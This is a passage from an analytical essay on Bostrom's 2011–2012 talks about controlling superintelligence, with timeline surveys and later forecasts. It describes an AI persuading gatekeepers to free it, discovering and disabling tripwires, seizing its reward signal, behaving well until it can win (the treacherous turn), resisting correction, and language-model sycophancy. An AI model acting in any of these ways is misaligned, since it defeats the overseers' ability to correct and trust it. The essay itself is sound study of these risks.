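Bostrom developed this reply in the 2012 paper as the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational, but such a man might still be a superb planner, and Bostrom fears superb planners with strange goals. He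 allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis establishes only what is possible. A defender of AI could accept it and still expect engineers to choose goals well, since they don't choose them at random. Bostrom answers that a goal such as calculating the digits of pi is probably easier to build into a machine than human welfare. The whole case for alarm depends on this claim about engineering.

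### One agent or many

The argument also depends on whether the machine has rivals. A singleton would have none. Bostrom told the students that a singleton could be an AI or a tyranny, but it could also be a democratic world government or a self-enforcing moral code. Any of these could control evolution within its borders, for instance by taxing some kinds of life and subsidising others.

Without a singleton, agents would compete, and selection could shape them. Selection has much effect only if many variants compete for resources over many rounds. Bostrom doubted that the process would look like biological evolution, because software minds need not die and could rewrite themselves. An agent that foresaw its own defeat could change its strategy before a competitor eliminated it, so anticipation alone might produce the effects of a long struggle almost immediately.

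Competition complicates the list of instrumental aims. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom admits that an agent may sometimes have good reason to change its final goals, and two of his four reasons involve other agents. For example, a machine that nobody trusts might adopt honesty as a final goal, and let others verify it, to make deals. His boldest predictions about resources concern a superintelligent singleton, which could spread through space using little more than the resources needed to build one successful self-copying probe. He says "we do not currently fully comprehend" the strategic questions that arise when there may be equally powerful rivals. The paperclip story is thus most convincing when one machine gets far ahead of everyone else. In his later slides, *The Road Ahead*, Bostrom allowed for both a single dominant machine and competing ones, and thought that things could easily go wrong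 in either case.

### How soon

Someone in the 2011 audience asked whether there was a particular year to aim for. Bostrom said that nobody knows and recommended a very "smeared out" probability distribution, with some chance of success in ten or twenty years, more in thirty, forty or fifty (about 2041 to 2061), and some in eighty or two hundred. The previous question had been about uploading human minds to computers, so it is not quite certain which technology he meant.

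Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, also polled participants at the January 2011 conference. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups, one of them from the Oxford conferences of December 2012. The years in the table are medians.

| | January 2011 conference | December 2012 conferences | All four groups, 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
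| Replies | 35 (about 41%) | 72 of 111 | 170 of 549 |
| 10% chance by | 2028 | 2022 | 2022 |
| 50% chance by | 2050 | 2040 | 2040 |
| 90% chance by | 2150 | 2065 | 2075 |

In the 2011 survey, the machine had to replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including scientific creativity, while in the later survey it only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person. This difference may explain some of the ten-year gap in the middle row. The last column is also less independent than it looks, because the Oxford participants supplied 42 per cent of the replies. In each of the other three groups, the median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2048 or 2050.

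The Oxford group's median respondent gave a 90 per cent chance of superintelligence within thirty years of the first human-level machine, and the group put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24 per cent on average. Among the hundred most cited authors in AI, only 29 of whom replied, the figures were 50 and 8 per cent. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether sceptics had stayed away. Sandberg wrote in *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011) that the people who answer such surveys seem to share a similar mental model, so their agreement is weak evidence.

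Forecasts have since moved much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. That is close to Bostrom's engineering threshold. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a harder target than the one used in either Oxford survey.

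Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such an acceleration was under 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below one half, "but not so far under".

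If these forecasts are right, the Oxford medians were too late by a decade or more. Bostrom's answer fits them better, since 2027 is sixteen years after he gave it and he had allowed for ten or twenty. But his forecast ran from ten years to two hundred, and a range that wide was unlikely to be wrong.

In 2003 Bostrom thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence carefully but as soon as possible, because it could protect us from dangerous nanotechnology. By 2011 he no longer saw a reason to hurry.

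### An explosion that began with writing

Fears of a sudden change rest on the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, in which a machine designs a cleverer machine, which designs one cleverer still. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, thought the explosion had started long ago. She spoke at the Oxford Martin School on 13 May 2014, at an event that Bostrom's Programme co-hosted. According to the abstract in the Oxford Martin School's *Containing the intelligence explosion* (2014), she would argue that the phrase describes the effect of humanity and its culture on the planet since the invention of writing, arguably the first form of AI, and that new technology is speeding the process up. She proposed to control it through the people who take part in it, by giving the public and policymakers a clearer understanding of AI. She also planned to ask whether it helps to speak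 of "the" singularity as a future event.

History supports Bryson's account. It explains how human power could grow so much while human brains stayed the same, which Bostrom's comparison with chimpanzees does not. Bostrom had already given a partial answer in the 2003 paper, where he denies that corporations or the scientific community are superintelligences. He argues that they are too loosely integrated to count as single intellects, and that they do many things worse than one person can, such as holding a real-time conversation.

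Bryson could accept all that and still say that the intelligence explosion happens in the community. But civilisation has so far depended on people at every step. Because it was made of humans, it could not get far ahead of human thought or do without them. A paperclip maximiser would have neither limit. METR's estimate for Anthropic still fits Bryson's picture, in which people and their tools accelerate together. A superhuman AI researcher would fit it much less well, because the company that owned one would no longer need the people.

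## How to control a superintelligence: the talks of 2011 and 2012

The makers of a superintelligence could try to limit what it can do or shape what it wants to do. Bostrom called these approaches *capability control* and *motivation selection*. He explained the distinction to the Oxford Transhumanists in October 2011 and used it again in his keynote of December 2012. It is unclear whether he drew it in his earliest known lecture on the control problem, in January 2011, because the conference report mentions only a discussion of foresight.

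In the same session that January, Moshe Looks of Google described how very large data sets might lead to a statistical kind of intelligence very different from traditional AI. Nine months later, a student asked Bostrom how anyone could control a machine of roughly that sort, and his answer holds up better today than the rest of the transcript.

### Limiting what the machine can do

The most obvious form of capability control is to lock the machine in a box, with no internet connection and no robots to act through. But the machine would be useless unless people could communicate with it, and according to Elektor, Bostrom warned in the keynote that people are fallible too.

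As evidence for this, he had told the students about a role-playing game that Yudkowsky had run five times, playing an AI in a box while another person played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper only had to refuse to let the AI out during a couple of hours of online chat. Most of the gatekeepers started out convinced that they would never give in, but three of the five did. Bostrom doubted that people could resist a superintelligent persuader indefinitely if a human one could succeed in two hours. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is thin, because there were only five games, the players agreed to keep the conversations secret, and a gatekeeper in a game has much less to lose than a real one.

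A *tripwire* shuts the machine down if it does something suspicious. According to Elektor, Bostrom objected that the designers would have to anticipate every suspicious behaviour, and that the machine might discover the tripwires and disable them. The first objection seems too strict, because a tripwire that caught just one kind of bad behaviour early might be enough to stop a dangerous project. The second is harder to answer, because the most dangerous machines would also be the best at noticing tripwires.

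Incentives are a third option. The makers could give the machine a reward signal whenever it behaved well, but a machine that valued the signal would have a reason to seize control of it, in the worst case by eliminating the people who stood in its way. Roman Yampolskiy studied a related problem in a paper for the conference on AI risks that followed the keynote. According to Müller's editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Yampolskiy asked how to prevent machines from finding simple but counterproductive ways to satisfy themselves.

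Engineers usually deal with imperfect safeguards by combining several. If a box, a tripwire and a reward scheme each fail independently one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But a machine clever enough to defeat one could probably defeat the others, so the true figure might be much closer to one in ten. Bostrom told the students that no method, "or even a combination of methods", was fully convincing yet.

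In the keynote he recommended assuming that a superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow. Capability control then fails almost by definition. The assumption is sensible for planning for the worst case, but too pessimistic about machines only slightly cleverer than their makers. A box might hold one of those long enough for people to work on its motives.

### Shaping what the machine wants

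One student asked how we could control a machine's mind when it is so hard to persuade people to live in a civilised way. Bostrom replied that people already have motives when we start persuading them, whereas an AI's makers can choose its values from the beginning. They would have to choose well, because a powerful machine with the wrong values would resist correction.

*Direct specification* means writing the values into the program. According to Elektor, Bostrom said that human values are "fragile and complex" and hard to code in a language such as C++. He had told the students that even pleasure, one of the simplest things proposed as the sole value, would be very difficult to define in physical terms. That would require something like a Schrödinger equation for pleasure, stating which atoms had to go where. According to Müller's summary, Miles Brundage argued at the conference on AI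 risks that any attempt to give a machine ethics faces serious limits, which come from the nature of ethics itself and not just from technical difficulty.

Alternatively, a machine could learn its values over time, as children do. Elektor calls this "indirect specification" and reports that Bostrom considered it one of the more promising approaches, although scientists don't really know how it works in humans. He wanted more research, and there was little to build on. The Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* announced a $1,000 prize from the Singularity Institute for the best safety paper at the two December meetings.

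In 2011 Bostrom had described one way people acquire values, which he called *value accretion*. Someone who falls in love, for example, comes to value another person for that person's own sake, having previously cared no more about them than about anyone else. But he also said that a human mind is like a crowd of little people who argue and make compromises, and he thought the makers of an AI might prefer a more transparent design with its goals in a clear hierarchy. These ideas are in tension, because a machine that acquired its values as we do might well end up with a mind as hard to read as ours.

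Müller objects more generally in his editorial that boxing a machine and making it friendly both assume that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals, rather like us, and it might not be. He adds that a superintelligence could be dangerous without being an agent, but that we would then know very little about the danger.

### The smile example

The student who asked about statistical methods pointed out that people might train a big neural network to do some task as well as a human without knowing how to give it a particular set of goals. Today's language models are networks of this kind. Bostrom replied that the makers could train such a machine on examples of good and bad actions and hold some back to test it. But they would have to run the tests before it became superintelligent, and a cleverer machine might classify the same cases quite differently.

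He illustrated this with what he called a classic bad idea for solving the control problem. Engineers reward an AI when people smile at it and discourage whatever makes them frown. This works well at first, because the AI can only get smiles by being pleasant and useful. Eventually it becomes clever enough to realise that it could also paralyse people's facial muscles in a constant beaming smile. Its goal is the same as before, but its behaviour changes completely. (The example probably goes back to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who suggested in 2001 that machines should learn to value human happiness as shown in faces and voices. He later published a note on his error, and PhilEvents lists two papers by him on AI safety for the day after Bostrom's keynote.)

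Fixing the smile directly is a *perverse instantiation* because it satisfies the goal as stated, but in a way the engineers would reject. The sudden change in behaviour is a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is capable enough to gain by stopping. Despite the name, the AI in this story never deceives anyone, and is pleasant only because that is the best way it has to get smiles. A machine that understood its situation might also behave well on purpose until it could win, like the paperclip maker that cooperates while its chances are poor. That would be harder to detect, since the machine could tell when its makers were testing it.

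Tests of behaviour would not reveal the problem in either case. Suppose the engineers think it equally likely that their AI wants people to be happy and that it only wants them to smile. While it is weak, both goals lead to the same behaviour, so it is certain to pass every test whichever goal it has. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has the right goal after passing is

(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5,

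which is where the engineers started. A thousand more tests would not help. They would have to look inside the machine, which is a good argument for the transparent design that Bostrom preferred.

They could also try to teach it what happiness is, but Bostrom thought the timing would be awkward. A machine less intelligent than a human would not understand ideas such as promoting peace, while a superintelligent one would understand them easily but might already be unfriendly and resist. There might be only a brief window, at roughly human level, when it was clever enough to learn but still too weak to resist. He suggested freezing the machine's development at that level and trying to load the values before letting it continue. But there might be no such window, because a machine could be far beyond us in some abilities while still below us in others.

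Part of this worry now looks dated, because language models learn to use words like "peace" and "kindness" from human writing long before they are superintelligent. But a machine can understand what we want without having the same goals.

The closest real counterpart to the smile example is *sycophancy*, language models' tendency to flatter and agree with their users. Companies train these models partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, and people often like being told they are right. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve our well-being, describes sycophancy as a predictable result. If the judgements reward affirmation, the model learns to confuse supporting the user with endorsing the user's beliefs. In reported cases of delusion, chatbots kept affirming frightened users' beliefs instead of suggesting mundane explanations.

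Experiments on friendliness point the same way. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers tuned several families of models to be warmer, a quality people like, and measured how often they answered incorrectly. The tuning raised the error rate by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions, and by 11 points when the user also stated a mistaken belief. The 3.4-point difference is the increase in sycophancy.

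The comparison with Bostrom's example is imperfect because these researchers trained the models for warmth itself and did not reward them for pleasing anyone. The cause of sycophancy is also in dispute, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests. That study compares models at different stages of training and measures, among other things, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back.

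This supports Bostrom's point about perverse instantiation, in a mild form. It is not evidence of a treacherous turn, because the models did not behave well up to some level of ability and then suddenly change. Flattery is also easy to notice, and OpenAI was able to withdraw updates that had made its models too flattering because the models could not stop it.

Paul Christiano, who invented the standard method of training language models on human feedback, is still pessimistic about controlling a superintelligence. According to Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better grading to help with the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of working. He hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves.

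### Letting the machine work out what we want

In 2011 Bostrom also considered having the machine solve part of the problem. Even if we knew exactly what we valued, we would still need a way to get an AI to share those values. But we don't know exactly, and there may be values that no one today recognizes. A fixed list of values would leave no room for moral growth.

*Indirect normativity* avoids the list by giving the AI a process for finding out what it should value. Bostrom's example was *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The AI would do what we would ask it to do if we were smarter and had thought about the problem for longer. "Coherent" refers to the wishes our improved selves would share. A list of values written by Europeans in 1700 might have permitted slavery, and an AI that followed the list would have preserved the mistake. An AI that worked out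 what they would have wanted after much more thought might have corrected it.

Bostrom had several doubts about the proposal. The AI would need to know whose wishes to extrapolate, and it is unclear whether "humanity" includes past generations, or embryos that died. Humanity might not be nice at its core, since there could be many sadists who behave well only because they fear punishment. A student asked whether the AI might conclude that after a thousand years of careful thought we would choose to let AIs take over. Bostrom agreed that it might. Perhaps we should then accept the verdict of our wiser selves, but he thought it was a lot to ask that we sacrifice ourselves and everybody else for an abstract idea we feel no strong connection to.

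He therefore thought it would be dangerous to run the process without a check at the end. But if people could reject each result and change the premises until they liked the answer, they would just be imposing their present views. A slave owner of 1700 could have kept changing the premises until the extrapolation approved of slavery. Bostrom suggested looking for a compromise but did not say what it would be. A single veto, which people could use to stop the process but not to steer it, might be one.

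The proposal also solves less of the engineering problem than it seems to. Somebody would still have to define "smarter" and "thought about it for longer" in terms a machine could use, and a machine could satisfy those definitions literally, too, without doing what people intended.

### The machine's interests, and those of minds inside it

Another student asked whether such drastic control over a thinking being was ethical. Bostrom warned against assuming that the machine would be like a human captive. If a brainwashed prisoner claims to enjoy serving, we suspect that a truer self wants to be free. An artificial mind might have no such self. An email program with a will of its own, he said, would presumably want to be a good email program. This doesn't settle whether it is right to create a mind that wants only to serve, and he acknowledged deep ethical questions about which minds we may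 create.

He thought these questions less urgent than human survival if a single superintelligence was about to appear. They would be more pressing if many humanlike minds, such as uploads, were gradually overtaking us. But even a single machine might commit what he called "thought crimes". To predict what people will do, it might simulate them in such detail that the simulations were conscious. It could create trillions of sentient beings just by thinking, mistreat some of them, and kill them all when it stopped. The same danger might arise if it simulated us to work out what we would want.

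The worry depends on whether a computer can be conscious. Bostrom said he had no official theory of consciousness, but he guessed that a computer reproducing a human brain's processes, down to individual neurons and synapses, would probably be conscious. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue can dismiss the problem. The problem may also be rarer than he feared, because good predictions seldom need that much detail, just as meteorologists can forecast rain without simulating every molecule of the air.

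### The same ideas in the book

*Superintelligence* was nearly complete by October 2013, ten months after the keynote. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), which is about the former Singularity Institute, one speaker mentions starting a reading group for the near-complete draft and getting some workshop participants to join. The last column of the table lists topics that have headings in the book but do not appear in the transcript or in Elektor's report, though Bostrom may have mentioned some of them in the keynote.

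| Chapter | Ideas already in the talks | What the book adds |
|---|---|---|
| 8, "Is the default outcome doom?" | Treacherous turn, perverse instantiation, conscious simulations ("mind crime") | Infrastructure profusion (turning everything within reach into equipment for the goal) |
| 9, "The control problem" | Boxing, incentives, tripwires, direct specification, indirect normativity | Stunting (limiting the machine's intellect), domesticity (giving it modest aims), augmentation (enhancing a mind that already has good motives) |
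| 12, "Acquiring values" | Learning from rewards, value accretion | Evolutionary selection, motivational scaffolding (a temporary goal to replace later), emulation modulation (adjusting the motives of uploaded minds), institution design |
| 13, "Choosing the criteria for choosing" | Coherent extrapolated volition, doubts about it, a final check | Models based on morality, "Do What I Mean", choices of decision theory and epistemology |

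### When to build one

The last question in October 2011 was why we should try to build a superintelligence at all. Bostrom answered that we should not do it now. He said a sane species would first solve the control problem, then take time to make sure it had not deluded itself, and then perhaps build one. But he expected humanity to build one as soon as it could. He compared us to a baby that shakes everything to see what happens, except that we may be in the jungle, where the noise attracts lions.

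Fifteen years later he sounds much less patient. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and ageing. He supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that they would have 1,400 if their risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the machine kills everyone immediately, building it now increases life expectancy provided that

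(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or *x* is below about 97 per cent. If a superintelligence would add only 20 years to our lives, the same reasoning gives a limit of 33 per cent.

This compares building the machine now with never building it. Waiting might be better than either, because safety research could reduce the risk, but some people will die in the meantime. At Bostrom's assumed death rate of one in forty per year, and with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points. In many of his models the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers will learn fastest once they have the system to study. The pause resembles his 2011 idea of freezing a machine at human level while teaching it values, but he no longer requires us to solve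 the control problem first.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who co-wrote a paper for the 2012 conference, finds this abhorrent. In *full speed ahead*, he describes Bostrom's paper as a case for AI accelerationism. Bostrom's conclusions are more guarded. He writes that his models do not by themselves imply any policy, since nobody fully controls the timing, and warns that a badly designed pause could drive research underground or become a permanent ban.

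More importantly, the paper counts only the interests of people who already exist. In 2014, *Superintelligence* already had a section headed "The person-affecting perspective favors speed", so Bostrom knew what this assumption implied. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he postponed the impersonal perspective, which includes future generations, to later work that "might never get done".

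That omission greatly changes the result. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die during a year's delay. Bostrom conservatively estimated in 2013 that extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives. On that estimate, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by just 6.2 × 10⁷ ÷ 10¹⁶, or 6.2 × 10⁻⁹. This is less than a millionth of a percentage point, compared with two percentage points when only existing people are counted.
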